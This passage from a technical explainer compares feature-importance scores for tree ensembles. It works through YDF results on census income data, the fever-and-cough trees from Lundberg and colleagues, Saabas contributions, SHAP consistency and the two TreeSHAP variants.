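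The data are the "Adult" dataset, US census records that machine-learning courses often use. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 14 features. Most have plain names, such as age and occupation. "Relationship" is the person's role in the household, such as husband, wife or child. "Capital gain" is profit from selling assets, in dollars. "Fnlwgt" is a survey weight, roughly the number of people the record represents.

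YDF sets aside about a tenth of the 22,792 training records to determine when to stop adding trees, and here it grows 163 trees on the other 20,533. The model correctly classifies 87.4% of the 9,769 people in the test data. Predicting "$50,000 or less" for everyone would be correct for 75.9% of them.

### The lists

YDF's *CLI User Manual* defines the scores. `SUM_SCORE` is total gain, `NUM_NODES` is split count, and `NUM_AS_ROOT` is the number of trees with the feature at the root. `INV_MEAN_MIN_DEPTH`, called inverse depth below, is higher for features that appear nearer the top of the trees. Four more are permutation scores with different error measures, and the last is mean absolute SHAP.

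Arithmetic helps match the lists to these definitions. The root counts add up to 163, one for each tree. In one of the permutation lists, multiplying any score by 9,769, the number of people in the test data, gives a whole number, as it must for a change in accuracy on that data. For example, shuffling capital gain lowers accuracy by 0.050159, which is 490 more wrong predictions.

The table shows six of the 14 features, with each feature's place in the full list in brackets.

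| Feature | Total gain | Split count | Roots | Inverse depth | Extra errors when shuffled | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 3,019 (1) | 262 (9) | 17 (4) | 0.206 (6) | 169 (3) | 0.57 (3) |
| Capital gain | 2,066 (2) | 325 (6) | 26 (1=) | 0.215 (4) | 490 (1) | 0.47 (4) |
| Marital status | 1,108 (4) | 210 (11) | 20 (3) | 0.213 (5) | 143 (6) | 0.73 (1) |
| Occupation | 1,094 (5) | 722 (1) | 2 (12) | 0.220 (2) | 183 (2) | 0.36 (5) |
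| Age | 582 (8) | 483 (3) | 26 (1=) | 0.227 (1) | 160 (4) | 0.63 (2) |
| Race | 5 (14) | 21 (14) | 9 (9) | 0.180 (13) | 5 (12) | 0.04 (14) |

Five of these six features come first, or tie for first, on at least one list. An analyst using the same model could report relationship, occupation, age, capital gain or marital status as the most important predictor of income, depending on the list.

Occupation and relationship swap places because split count ignores how much gain each split produces. Occupation has nearly three times as many splits as relationship, but its average gain per split is 1.5, against 11.5 for relationship. Ranking by average gain would produce another order, with relationship first and education level, coded as a number, second. Education level is only sixth by total gain and twelfth by split count.

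Capital gain comes first on all four permutation lists, but its lead depends on the error measure. Under accuracy, its score is 2.7 times that of the runner-up, occupation. Under AUC, its score is 1.8 times that of the runner-up, age. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher prediction than a randomly chosen low earner. Under average precision, which penalises a model for placing low earners among its highest predictions, capital gain scores 5.2 times as high as age, again the runner-up. This lead is probably so large because people with large capital gains get some of the model's highest predictions. Shuffling the column gives many of those gains to low earners, who then move to the top.

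On mean absolute SHAP, capital gain is only fourth, because that score averages over everyone and few people have a large capital gain.

The lists disagree most about the survey weight. It ranks second by split count, with 515 splits, because a nearly continuous column offers many places to split. Yet shuffling its values leads to three fewer errors. That difference is small enough to be chance, especially since YDF's *GradientBoostedTreesModel* shuffles each column only once by default. According to Google's course, a feature with this combination of scores can make a model worse.

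The course also advises reading several lists together, since a feature that scores well on all of them is probably important. Capital gain is the only one of the 14 features in the top six of every list, so it probably matters, but the lists don't show how much it changes a prediction.

### The root and a deeper split

The tutorial prints the first of the 163 trees in full, so readers can check the common assumption that the feature at the top of a tree diagram has the largest effect.

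The root splits people by whether they are a husband or wife. The next split divides the 11,320 people who are neither by whether their capital gain is at least $7,073.50. For each node, the printout lists the number of people who reach it and the tree's average output for them. The shares of high earners follow from these outputs.

| | Root: relationship | Deeper split: capital gain |
|---|---|---|
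| People who reach the split | 20,533 | 11,320 |
| People who answer yes | 9,213 | 199 |
| Average output, yes | +0.117 | +0.398 |
| Average output, no | −0.095 | −0.104 |
| Difference in output | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| High earners, yes | 45.0% | 96.0% |
| High earners, no | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Gain | 752 | 162 |

The deeper split separates the predictions 2.4 times as far as the root does, but gets 22% of the credit.

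The gains follow from the formula n·p(1−p)·D², with D as the difference in the share of high earners:

relationship: 20,533 × 0.247 × 0.385² ≈ 752

capital gain: 11,320 × 0.0173 × 0.910² ≈ 162

The squared difference is 5.6 times as large for the capital gain split as for the relationship split. But 1.8 times as many people reach the relationship split, and its p(1−p), which measures how evenly it divides them, is 14.3 times as large. Depth therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap in credit, and most of the gap comes from the rarity of large capital gains.

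Moving capital gain to the root would not have closed the gap. The same tree also splits husbands and wives on capital gain, at $5,095.50. Those above that threshold and the 199 together make 936 people with large gains, of whom 917 are high earners, compared with 20% of everyone else. A root split that separated these 936 people from the rest would have a gain of about 540, though this figure is rough because a real split would need one threshold for everybody. The tree would still have split on relationship at the root, even though the difference in the share of high earners is twice as large for capital gain.

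### What 0.21 and 0.50 mean

The outputs are in log-odds and already include the learning rate, which YDF's *GradientBoostedTreesLearner* gives as 0.1 by default.

About 23.8% of the 20,533 people are high earners, so the model starts everyone at log-odds of −1.16. Adding the average outputs from the first tree raises the predicted probability to about 26.0% for husbands and wives and lowers it to 22.1% for everyone else. Within the second group, the probability is 31.8% for people with large capital gains and 22.0% for the others. These steps are small because 162 more trees follow.

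Gain is in different units from the outputs. Each tree fits the errors that remain, and these are differences in probability: a high earner predicted at 23.8% has an error of 0.762. To turn the average error in a leaf into log-odds, YDF divides it by the average curvature of the loss, the h of the earlier formulas, and multiplies it by the learning rate. In the first tree, h is 0.238 × 0.762, or 0.181, for everyone. The root's difference of 0.385 in the share of high earners therefore becomes

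0.385 × 0.1 / 0.181 ≈ 0.21

According to Google's course, YDF always adjusts the leaves for curvature but uses curvature to choose splits only if the user turns that option on. The gains of 752 and 162 are therefore reductions in the squared error of probabilities. Using 0.21 and 0.50 as D gives about 228 and 49 instead, which have the same ratio. In later trees, h differs from person to person, so the conversion varies from split to split.

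### Changing one person's answers

Part of the 0.21 may come from other ways in which husbands and wives differ from everyone else, such as age, education and work. Changing one feature for a single person avoids this problem.

A suitable example from the tutorial is a 39-year-old man who has never married, does clerical work, has a bachelor's degree and made a capital gain of $2,174. The first tree gives these outputs when we change one or both of his answers.

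| Relationship | Capital gain | Output of the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a family | $2,174 | −0.030 |
| Husband | $2,174 | 0.116 |
| Not in a family | $10,000 | 0.420 |
| Husband | $10,000 | 0.419 |

Making him a husband raises the output by 0.145, and giving him a capital gain of $10,000 raises it by 0.450, about three times as much. (A husband who has never married is an odd case, but this tree does not use marital status.) If he already has the capital gain, making him a husband barely changes the output. For him, the effect of the feature at the root therefore depends on a feature further down the tree.

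YDF's documentation warns that interpreting a model with many trees by looking at just one is misleading. The full model gives this man a 1.9% chance of being a high earner, which is 2.80 log-odds below the starting point, and the first tree contributes 0.03 of that drop.

The first tree has a much larger share of the importance scores. Its 27 splits have a combined gain of about 1,620, or 14% of the total for all 163 trees. The root split alone accounts for a quarter of the total gain for the "relationship" feature, which is used in 262 splits. As in the two-feature example, the largest gains come at the start of boosting, so the feature used in the first root split gets a lot of credit right away.

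### What an early split does show

The first tree splits on relationship at its root because no other single split of the training examples would have reduced the error more. YDF by default tries every feature at each node, so it compared relationship with all the other features.

The result does not show how close the other features came. The first tree never splits on marital status, yet marital status has the highest mean absolute SHAP value for the whole model. Most husbands and wives are also listed as married, so marital status probably had little to add once the root had split on relationship.

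An early split is also based on more data. Deep in the first tree, a split on the survey weight divides 41 people. Ten of the 13 with lower weights are high earners, compared with five of the 28 with higher weights. The outputs on the two sides differ by 0.33, more than at the root. But a survey weight describes how the sample was drawn, and with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The capital gain split is much more trustworthy, since 191 of its 199 people are high earners. A large difference far down a tree is worth checking against the number of people in the split.

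This split on survey weight has a gain of only 3.1, so it adds very little to the feature's total gain, but it adds one to the feature's split count, just as the root split does for its own feature.

SAS cautions in its manual for single trees that the most important variables might not be near the top. In an ensemble, the top is itself hard to identify because each tree has its own root. In the census model, each of the 14 features is the root of at least one tree, and the survey weight is the root of ten.

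Nine trees split on race at the root, and only two split on occupation there. However, the 21 splits on race have a total gain of 5.4, compared with 1,094 for the splits on occupation. Even if all of race's gain came from its nine root splits, they would average 0.6 each. The average split in the model has more than four times that gain, and the root split of the first tree has more than 1,200 times that gain.

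Race can be chosen for a root split with so little gain because every tree needs a root split. Boosting gradually reduces the errors that a single split over the whole dataset can remove. Late in training, the best available root split may therefore have very little gain, while splits deeper in the same tree can still correct larger errors within smaller groups. Occupation seems to be useful mainly for these deeper splits. In the first tree, it is used for four splits, all at the fourth or fifth level.

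### Scores that reward depth

Some importance scores are based on a feature's position in the trees. The simplest is the number of trees that split on the feature at the root. This score excludes all lower splits, and it counts the 752-point root of the first tree and a nearly worthless root on race equally.

YDF's inverse depth uses the whole tree. For each path from the root to a leaf, the library finds where the feature first appears, counting the root as depth 0. It averages these depths over all paths and trees and converts the average, d, into

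inverse depth = 1/(1 + d)

A feature at the root of every tree would score 1. In the census model, age has the highest score, 0.227, which corresponds to an average depth of 3.4. Sex has the lowest, 0.178, which corresponds to an average depth of 4.6. Sex accounts for only 41 splits in 163 trees, so at least 122 of the trees don't use it. The library therefore presumably treats a missing feature as if it appeared at the end of the path.

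The paths in this model have at most five splits, which keeps the scores in a narrow range. Age scores only 28% higher than sex, although its mean absolute SHAP is 4.6 times as high and its total gain 12 times as high. The text bars in the tutorial hide how close the two scores are because they start at the lowest score instead of zero, so age gets 16 marks and sex gets none.

The two depth-based lists also disagree with each other. Occupation ranks second by inverse depth and twelfth by number of roots. It is rarely the root of a tree, but it has more than four splits per tree, which means many paths reach one before they end.

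Two R packages for random forests, grf and drf, combine depth with split count. Their forests can estimate more than averages, such as the quantiles of an outcome. The documentation for drf, under *Variable Importance*, describes the score as a simple weighted sum of how often the forest splits on a feature at each depth. By default, it considers only the first four levels. If s_k is the feature's share of the splits at level k, with the root as level 1, the score is

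importance = (s₁ + s₂/4 + s₃/9 + s₄/16) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16)

The root level makes up 70% of the total weight, so this formula would give relationship a score of 0.70 from a single split in the first census tree. Capital gain would get 0.13, from one of the two splits at the second level, two of the four at the third and one of the seven at the fourth. Relationship would score more than five times as high as capital gain, although the capital gain split moves the predictions 2.4 times as far.

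The divisors 4, 9 and 16 come from a setting called the decay exponent, which is 2 by default. Setting it to 0 would give all four levels equal weight and lower the score for relationship to 0.25. Capital gain would then rank first with 0.29, even though the tree and its predictions would not change.

The example on grf's *Variable Importance* page tests the score on simulated data in which only the first of ten features affects the outcome. In each of the 250 records, the outcome is that feature multiplied by random noise, so the feature controls how widely the outcome varies. Because the forest estimates quantiles, it can detect a change in spread even when the average stays the same.

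The first feature scores 0.31, three times as much as any other, so the score identifies it correctly. But the nine irrelevant features, whose true effect is zero, share the remaining 0.69. Their individual scores range from 0.05 to 0.10, and one scores almost twice as much as another. The trees keep splitting even when only irrelevant features are available, and a weighted count of splits gives the same weight to useless and useful splits at the same level.

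## Fever and cough: two small trees

In the first census tree, the root got more credit than a deeper split that moved the predictions further. When two features work together, the root can instead get too little credit. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two invented trees small enough to check by hand.

Each tree predicts a risk score for a disease from two yes/no features, fever and cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and both trees predict every outcome exactly.

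| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |
| Average | | 20 | 25 |

In Model A, only people with both symptoms have a score above zero. Its tree splits on fever first and then on cough. Model B adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first.

In Model A, adding a cough raises the score by 80 for people with a fever and by 0 for people without one, an average of 40. In Model B, the increases are 90 and 10, an average of 50. The average effect of fever is 40 in both models. A good importance score should therefore give the two features equal importance in Model A and rank cough higher in Model B.

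### A larger effect and a lower gain

Here gain is the reduction in mean squared error, so we multiply each split's p(1−p)·D² by the share of people who reach it. In Model A, the average score is 0 without a fever and 40 with one. Among the half of people who have a fever, it is 0 without a cough and 80 with one.

Model A, fever: 0.25 × 40² = 400

Model A, cough: 0.5 × 0.25 × 80² = 800

In Model B, the average score is 0 without a cough and 50 with one. Among people with a cough, it is 10 without a fever and 90 with one.

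Model B, cough: 0.25 × 50² = 625

Model B, fever: 0.5 × 0.25 × 80² = 800

Cough now has a larger effect, but its gain has dropped from 800 to 625. Its share of the total gain has fallen from 67% to 44%, and fever now ranks first although its effect has not changed.

A much smaller bonus for cough would have lowered its gain further. In Model A, fever and cough would each have a gain of 400 at the root, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Any bonus for cough breaks the tie and moves cough to the root. A bonus of a hundredth of a point would cut its gain from 800 to about 400, and cough would need a bonus of about 16.6 points to get back to 800. If Model A had split on cough first, cough's gain would have started at 400, and its rise to 625 would not have seemed odd.

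Split counts do not reflect the change in effect, because they do not depend on how a split changes the predictions. If each tree keeps only its useful splits, each feature has a count of 1 in both models. The trees in the paper also have a third split, which separates two nearly identical leaves. (Lundberg and colleagues explain in a footnote that they rounded away the small differences.) This third split uses whichever feature is not at the root, so the count for cough falls from 2 to 1.

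Permutation importance does better, since cough scores higher in Model B than in Model A while fever's score stays the same. Shuffling changes a person's entry for cough half the time. In Model A, a changed entry adds a squared error of 80², or 6,400, for the half of people with a fever and nothing for the others. That averages 3,200 per changed entry, so the average increase over everyone is 0.5 × 3,200, or 1,600. In Model B, the squared errors are 8,100 for people with a fever and 100 for the others, and the average increase is 2,050. For fever, the average increase is 1,600 in both models.

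| Score | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the prediction | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Total gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count, with the useless split | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

### Where the joint effect goes

Write F for fever and C for cough, and let each be +1 when the symptom is present and −1 when it is absent. The two models are then

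Model A = 20 + 20·F + 20·C + 20·F·C

Model B = 25 + 20·F + 25·C + 20·F·C

The last term is an interaction, which depends on the combination of symptoms and belongs to neither feature alone. The four combinations are equally common, so the terms are uncorrelated and each adds the square of its coefficient to the variance. In Model A, fever, cough and the interaction each add 400.

A split at the root uses only the average difference its feature makes, so it removes only the error from that feature's own term. The root split has already separated people by one symptom, so a lower split on the other symptom can remove the error from both its own term and the interaction. In Model A, cough is the lower split and gets 400 from its own term plus 400 from the interaction. In Model B, cough's own term rises to 625, but cough is now at the root, so the 400 from the interaction goes to fever.

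Shuffling either symptom breaks the interaction, so permutation importance counts the interaction for both features, whatever the order of the splits. The score for cough in Model B is 2 × (625 + 400). Because permutation scores count the interaction twice, they are unsuitable as shares of a total.

An exclusive "or" is an extreme case, in which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature predicts the outcome alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. The root split has zero gain, and all the gain comes from splitting on the other feature below it.

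### When the root gets too much

The root of the first census tree divided more people than the capital gain split, and divided them more evenly, which raised its score. Fever and cough both divide people 50/50. Only half of the people reach the lower split, but its D is twice as large, and because D is squared, this more than makes up for the smaller number of people.

Correlation between features can also inflate the importance of the feature at the root. Suppose a third model adds 40 points for each symptom, with no interaction, but 90% of people have both symptoms or neither. The root split then creates groups with averages of 4 and 76 points, because most people with one symptom also have the other. Its gain is 1,296, nine times the total gain of 144 from the splits on the other symptom, even though the two symptoms have equal effects.

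So the feature at the root gets credit for the information that the two features share, and the feature below it gets credit for the effect that they produce only together. If the features neither overlap nor interact, the order of the splits does not change their total gain. In the rent tree, the garden has a total gain of 162,000 whether the algorithm splits on it before or after size.

### The Saabas method

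Split order also affects explanations of single predictions. In 2014 Ando Saabas, a blogger on data science, described a way to break down a random forest's prediction in a post titled *Interpreting random forests*. Every node of a tree has an average outcome. The method follows an example from the root to its leaf and credits each change in the average to the feature that the tree has just split on:

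prediction = average at the root + sum of the features' contributions

For a forest, the method averages the contributions over the trees. Saabas saw it as a way to explain to an analyst why, for instance, a model had flagged a card payment as fraudulent. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the fever and cough paper, notes that XGBoost used this method at the time to explain single predictions.

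For a patient with both symptoms, the average in Model A goes from 20 to 40 after the split on fever and to 80 after the split on cough, so fever contributes 20 and cough contributes 40. In Model B, the average goes from 25 to 50 after the split on cough and to 90 after the split on fever, so cough contributes 25 and fever contributes 40. Cough gets 15 points less credit in Model B, even though it matters more in that model.

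With other kinds of interaction, the root can get too much credit for a single prediction. If either symptom were enough for a score of 80, the average would be 60. For a patient with both, a root split on fever would raise the prediction from 60 to 80, leaving no credit for cough. Across all patients, cough would still have twice the gain of fever, because an interaction can push a single prediction up or down but can only add to the variance.

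Saabas acknowledged in a later post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016), that a sum of separate contributions cannot represent an interaction, using the exclusive "or" as an example. Any method that returns one number per feature has to divide the joint effect among the features somehow.

In these two trees, each feature's gain is the average of its squared Saabas contributions. In Model A, fever contributes 20 points up or down for everyone, so its average square is 400. Cough contributes 40 points up or down for half the people and nothing for the rest, so its average square is 800. The average absolute contribution is 20 for both features. In Model B, it is 20 for fever and 25 for cough, the same as mean absolute SHAP. Gain ranks the features wrongly here because squaring gives more weight to a contribution that is concentrated in fewer people.

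*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result that explains this agreement. Suppose that all combinations of a set of yes/no features are equally common and that each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. A feature's mean absolute contribution is then half the average change from flipping it, however the method weights the different orders. An average effect of 50 therefore gives a score of 25. The contributions for a single patient still depend on the order.

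### Averaging over both orders

SHAP values deal with the problem by using every order in which the features could be revealed. When one symptom is unknown, the calculation finds the expected score by following both branches of any split on that symptom and weighting them by the number of training examples in each. In Model B, the expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90, or 50, for someone with a cough whose fever status is unknown. It is 45 for someone with a fever whose cough status is unknown.

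For a patient with both symptoms in Model B, the starting point is the average of 25.

| Order of revelation | Expected score | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 25, 45, 90 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough, then fever | 25, 50, 90 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | | 30 | 35 |

The Saabas method uses only the cough-then-fever row, because the tree splits in that order. In Model A, fever gets 20 in one order and 40 in the other, and cough gets 40 and 20, so each averages 30. When cough's effect grows, its average rises from 30 to 35 and fever's stays at 30.

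The same calculation for every kind of patient in Model B gives the score for the whole model.

| Patient | Prediction | SHAP, fever | SHAP, cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| Both symptoms | 90 | +30 | +35 |
| Average size | | 20 | 25 |

For the patient with both symptoms, each feature gets its own term and half of the interaction, so fever gets 20 + 10 and cough gets 25 + 10. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues also introduce, show the interaction separately. They would be 20 for fever alone, 25 for cough alone and 20 for the interaction, stored as two entries of 10.

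Averaging over both orders would also correct gain. If fever were at the root of Model B, fever would have a gain of 400 and cough 1,025. Averaging these with the gains from the actual tree gives 600 for fever and 825 for cough, compared with 600 each in Model A. A random forest incidentally does some of this averaging if some of its trees start with fever and others with cough. Lundberg and colleagues proved in 2019 that Saabas values for yes/no features equal SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with random splits.

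Real ensembles are finite and choose most of their splits greedily. Boosting may not vary the order of the splits at all. If a boosted model used trees like these with squared error, every tree would make the same splits, as in the rent example, and the importance scores would still have a ratio of 800 to 625 after a hundred trees.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways, but the 14 census features can be ordered in about 87 billion. Many of these orders reveal the same set of features before the one in question, so a calculation needs only the 16,384 possible sets. Going through them all is still slow for a large model, and the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. Tree SHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, sends all the sets through a tree together and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of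 doubling with each feature.

### Longer chains of conditions

The root's share shrinks further when more features must be present together. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) examined trees for multi-way AND functions, where the output is high only if every feature in a list is present. The features play identical roles, but the Saabas method assigns much less credit to those near the root than to those near the leaves.

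Suppose five independent symptoms are each present in half the population, and a score is 320 for a person with all five and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 10. For a person with all five symptoms, each split on the way down the tree doubles the expected score, so the contributions are as follows.

| Level of the split | Saabas contribution | SHAP value | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 10 | 62 | 100 |
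| 2 | 20 | 62 | 200 |
| 3 | 40 | 62 | 400 |
| 4 | 80 | 62 | 800 |
| 5 | 160 | 62 | 1,600 |

The root feature gets 3% of the gain, although it accounts for a fifth of the effect. Lundberg and colleagues find this pattern particularly troubling because a greedy algorithm tends to split on the most important features first. In a real model, gain may therefore understate the most important feature more than any other.

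The 2019 paper also tested whether this matters for choosing features. The simulations had 200 candidate features, only some of which affected the outcome, through strong three-way interactions. Over 1,000 datasets, mean absolute SHAP ranked more of the relevant features at the top than total gain or permutation importance did. This held for single trees and for ensembles of ten, though most boosted models have far more trees.

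### How people divide the credit

For the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide the credit in Model A. They did not select participants for knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw the tree, learned that a person's risk had risen from 20 to 80 after doctors found both a fever and a cough, and divided the 60-point increase between the symptoms however they liked. Lundberg and colleagues reported that SHAP's equal split, 30 points each, matched people's intuition better than the Saabas split of 20 and 40.

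Model A is an easy test because the symptoms play identical roles, so an equal split is the obvious answer. A second study, in the 2019 paper, covered a wider range of cases by asking 33 people to explain three predictions from each of four small models, including an "or" and an exclusive "or". All the models ignored a third symptom, headache. The Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several cases with interactions. These results make SHAP values a natural way to explain a prediction to a person, but their agreement with intuition is weak evidence that they measure effects.

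### What consistency guarantees

Gain, split count and the Saabas method are not consistent. Consistency is formally defined for a single prediction. It depends on how much revealing a feature changes the expected output, given any set of other features already revealed. If that change is at least as large in a new model as in the old one for every such set, the feature's credit must not be lower in the new model.

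For the patient with both symptoms, revealing cough before fever adds 20 points in Model A and 25 in Model B. Revealing it after fever adds 40 points in Model A and 45 in Model B. Cough adds more in Model B in either order, so a consistent method cannot give it less credit there, but the Saabas method lowers its credit from 40 to 25.

This condition compares one feature across two models, not two features in the same model. A method that revealed fever before cough in every tree would be consistent, since the credit for cough would rise from 40 to 45, and its credits would add up to the prediction. Yet in Model A fever would get 20 and cough 40, although their roles are identical. A further requirement, symmetry, rules this out by giving features with identical roles identical credit. Karczmarz and colleagues list symmetry among the axioms behind Shapley values, but Lundberg and colleagues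 do not include it in their three properties.

Consistency also doesn't limit how much a score rises. Cubing every SHAP value would produce another consistent score, because a number's cube never falls when the number rises. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, fever would get 27,000 and cough 42,875, so cough would look 59% more important than fever instead of 17%. Permutation importance passes the consistency test in these two models even though it squares the effects.

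Mean absolute SHAP is exactly half the average effect here only because half the population has each symptom. A rarer cough would score lower, like the garden in the rent tree. If only one person in ten had a cough, its score in Model B would drop from 25 to 9, although its average effect would still be 50.

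## Mortality risk in 14,407 Americans: what Shapley-based scores add and where they fall short

In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues modelled how long Americans lived after a medical examination in the early 1970s and found many rare features with large effects but low mean absolute SHAP values.

The data come from NHANES I, a US health survey that examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974, and from a follow-up study that established who had died by 1992. Lundberg and colleagues kept the 14,407 people who had both follow-up data and common measurements such as blood pressure. Of these, 4,785 had a recorded death. They used 79 features.

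The mortality model is a boosted survival model trained with XGBoost. It predicts a person's hazard, the rate of death at a given time among similar people who are still alive. Its output is the logarithm of the hazard relative to a baseline, so adding 0.6 to the output multiplies the hazard by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The learning rate was only 0.001, and the final model has 6,765 trees, each with at most four levels of splits.

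### One bar or 14,407 dots

Lundberg and colleagues drew two charts of the model side by side. One is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, in which age comes first and sex second. The other, a summary plot, shows the SHAP values before averaging. Each feature has a row with one dot per person, positioned horizontally by that person's SHAP value. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values, and each dot's colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low.

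The dots for sex form two groups. Men have a log-hazard about 0.6 higher than women, which is roughly the effect of being seven years older. The bar for sex shows neither the direction of this difference nor its size.

Blood protein has a short bar, but its row has a long tail of dots to the right. High blood protein greatly raises the predicted risk for a few people and matters little for the rest. Many other medical measurements show the same pattern, and the long tails always point towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal measurement can signal an early death in many ways, but few measurements signal an unusually long life.

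The plots also show interactions. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value for blood pressure ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, which corresponds to a 22% to 82% higher hazard. Most of this variation comes from age, because high blood pressure adds more to the predicted risk of younger people. A single number for the effect of blood pressure would therefore be wrong for many people with the same reading.

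### Why the average hides rare risks

A small additive model shows how the averaging works. Suppose feature A adds 1 point to the prediction and half of all people have it. Feature B adds 4 points, but only one person in a hundred has it. The features are independent, and the model fits perfectly.

If a share p of people have a feature and its effect is D, the earlier formulas give p(1−p)·D² for gain per person, 2p(1−p)·D² for permutation importance with squared error, and 2p(1−p)·|D| for mean absolute SHAP.

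| | A | B | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the prediction | 1 | 4 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Gain per person | 0.250 | 0.158 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.500 | 0.317 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.500 | 0.079 | 6.3 to 1 |
| SHAP value for a person with the feature | +0.50 | +3.96 | |
| SHAP value for a person without it | −0.50 | −0.04 | |

All three importance scores rank A first, although B has four times the effect. For a person who has B, B's SHAP value is 3.96, about eight times as large as A's. B's average is much lower because each 3.96 is averaged with 99 values of 0.04 from people without B.

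B scores much further below A on mean absolute SHAP than on gain, because gain squares the effects, which partly makes up for B's rarity. To match A's score, B would need an effect of about 5 on gain but about 25 on mean absolute SHAP. An analyst who switches from gain to a SHAP bar chart to see effect sizes may therefore rank rare features with large effects even lower.

As with the garden in the rent tree, the effect is the difference between the two SHAP values. For B, this is 3.96 − (−0.04) = 4, and for A it is 1. The figure of 0.6 for sex is a comparison of this kind. When features interact, the difference varies from person to person, so the spread is worth reporting too.

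Rare effects are also harder to estimate. In a dataset of 14,407 people, a feature present in 1% occurs in about 144, of whom about 48 would have died at the average rate. A long tail in a summary plot shows what the model predicts for such people, but not how much data supports those predictions.

### Filling in the unknown features

TreeSHAP needs the expected output when some of a person's features are unknown, and it offers two ways of filling them in.

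The values for fever and cough came from the path-dependent variant. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, this variant weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

The interventional variant uses a background dataset, such as a sample of 200 people from the survey. It keeps the known features of the person in question, copies the unknown ones from each background person in turn, runs the model on these mixtures and averages the outputs:

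expected output = (1/R)·Σ f(known features of this person, other features of background person r)

Here f is the model and R is the number of background people. Copying values breaks the link between features. It can create a patient with anaemia but a normal haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells), which anaemia normally lowers. The model then makes predictions for people unlike any in its training data.

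Path-dependent values are cheaper. Their cost per person grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For the mortality model, with up to 16 leaves per tree, that is 6,765 × 16 × 4², or about 1.7 million steps. The interventional cost replaces the squared depth with the number of background people, so 200 of them require about 22 million steps. (Both counts leave out constant factors.)

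XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent variant, according to *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024). The separate SHAP package now uses the interventional variant by default, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023). An analyst can therefore get two different sets of SHAP values for the same model without having chosen either method.

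The two variants give the same answers when the features are independent and the dataset is large, but the mortality model's 79 features are not independent. Blood pressure, for example, tends to rise with age.

### Two trees with the same predictions

Filom and colleagues object to path-dependent values because these values can depend on the arrangement of a tree's splits, even when the predictions stay the same. In their example, only the signs of the two features, X₁ and X₂, matter.

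| | X₂ negative | X₂ positive |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ negative | 2.03 (33% of examples) | 1 (27%) |
| X₁ positive | 2.03 (1%) | 2 (39%) |

One tree splits on X₂ at the root and the other on X₁, but both reproduce this table exactly. The mean squared error left after the first split is 0.160 if the root uses X₂ and 0.158 if it uses X₁, so a slightly different sample could change which tree training produces.

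Consider an example with a negative X₁ and a positive X₂. Its prediction is 1, which is 0.74 below the average of 1.74. The parameters in the paper lead to these SHAP values:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X₂ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, X₁ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For this 27% of the data, the most important feature depends on the tree, because the algorithm handles an unknown X₂ differently in each one. If X₂ is at the root, the algorithm weights its branches by their shares of the whole dataset, 34% and 66%, and calculates an expected output of 1.35. If X₁ is at the root, the algorithm first follows the branch for negative X₁, where the shares are 55% and 45%, and calculates an expected output of 1.57. The interventional method uses the shares of the whole dataset in both cases.

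Gain has this fault to a much greater degree. The next table shows how much of the total goes to X₁ under each of three scores, computed on the whole dataset.

| Share of the total credited to X₁ | X₂ at the root | X₁ at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 79% | 22% |
| Mean absolute SHAP, path-dependent | 56% | 47% |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 51% | 51% |

Consistency does not prevent the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining single predictions, lists TreeSHAP as consistent, and it is consistent here. Moving X₁ to the root raises its contribution from −0.39 to −0.17 when the algorithm reveals it first, and from −0.59 to −0.40 when second, so its SHAP value rises from −0.490 to −0.287. Consistency applies to the expected outputs that the algorithm calculates, and these can change while every prediction stays the same.

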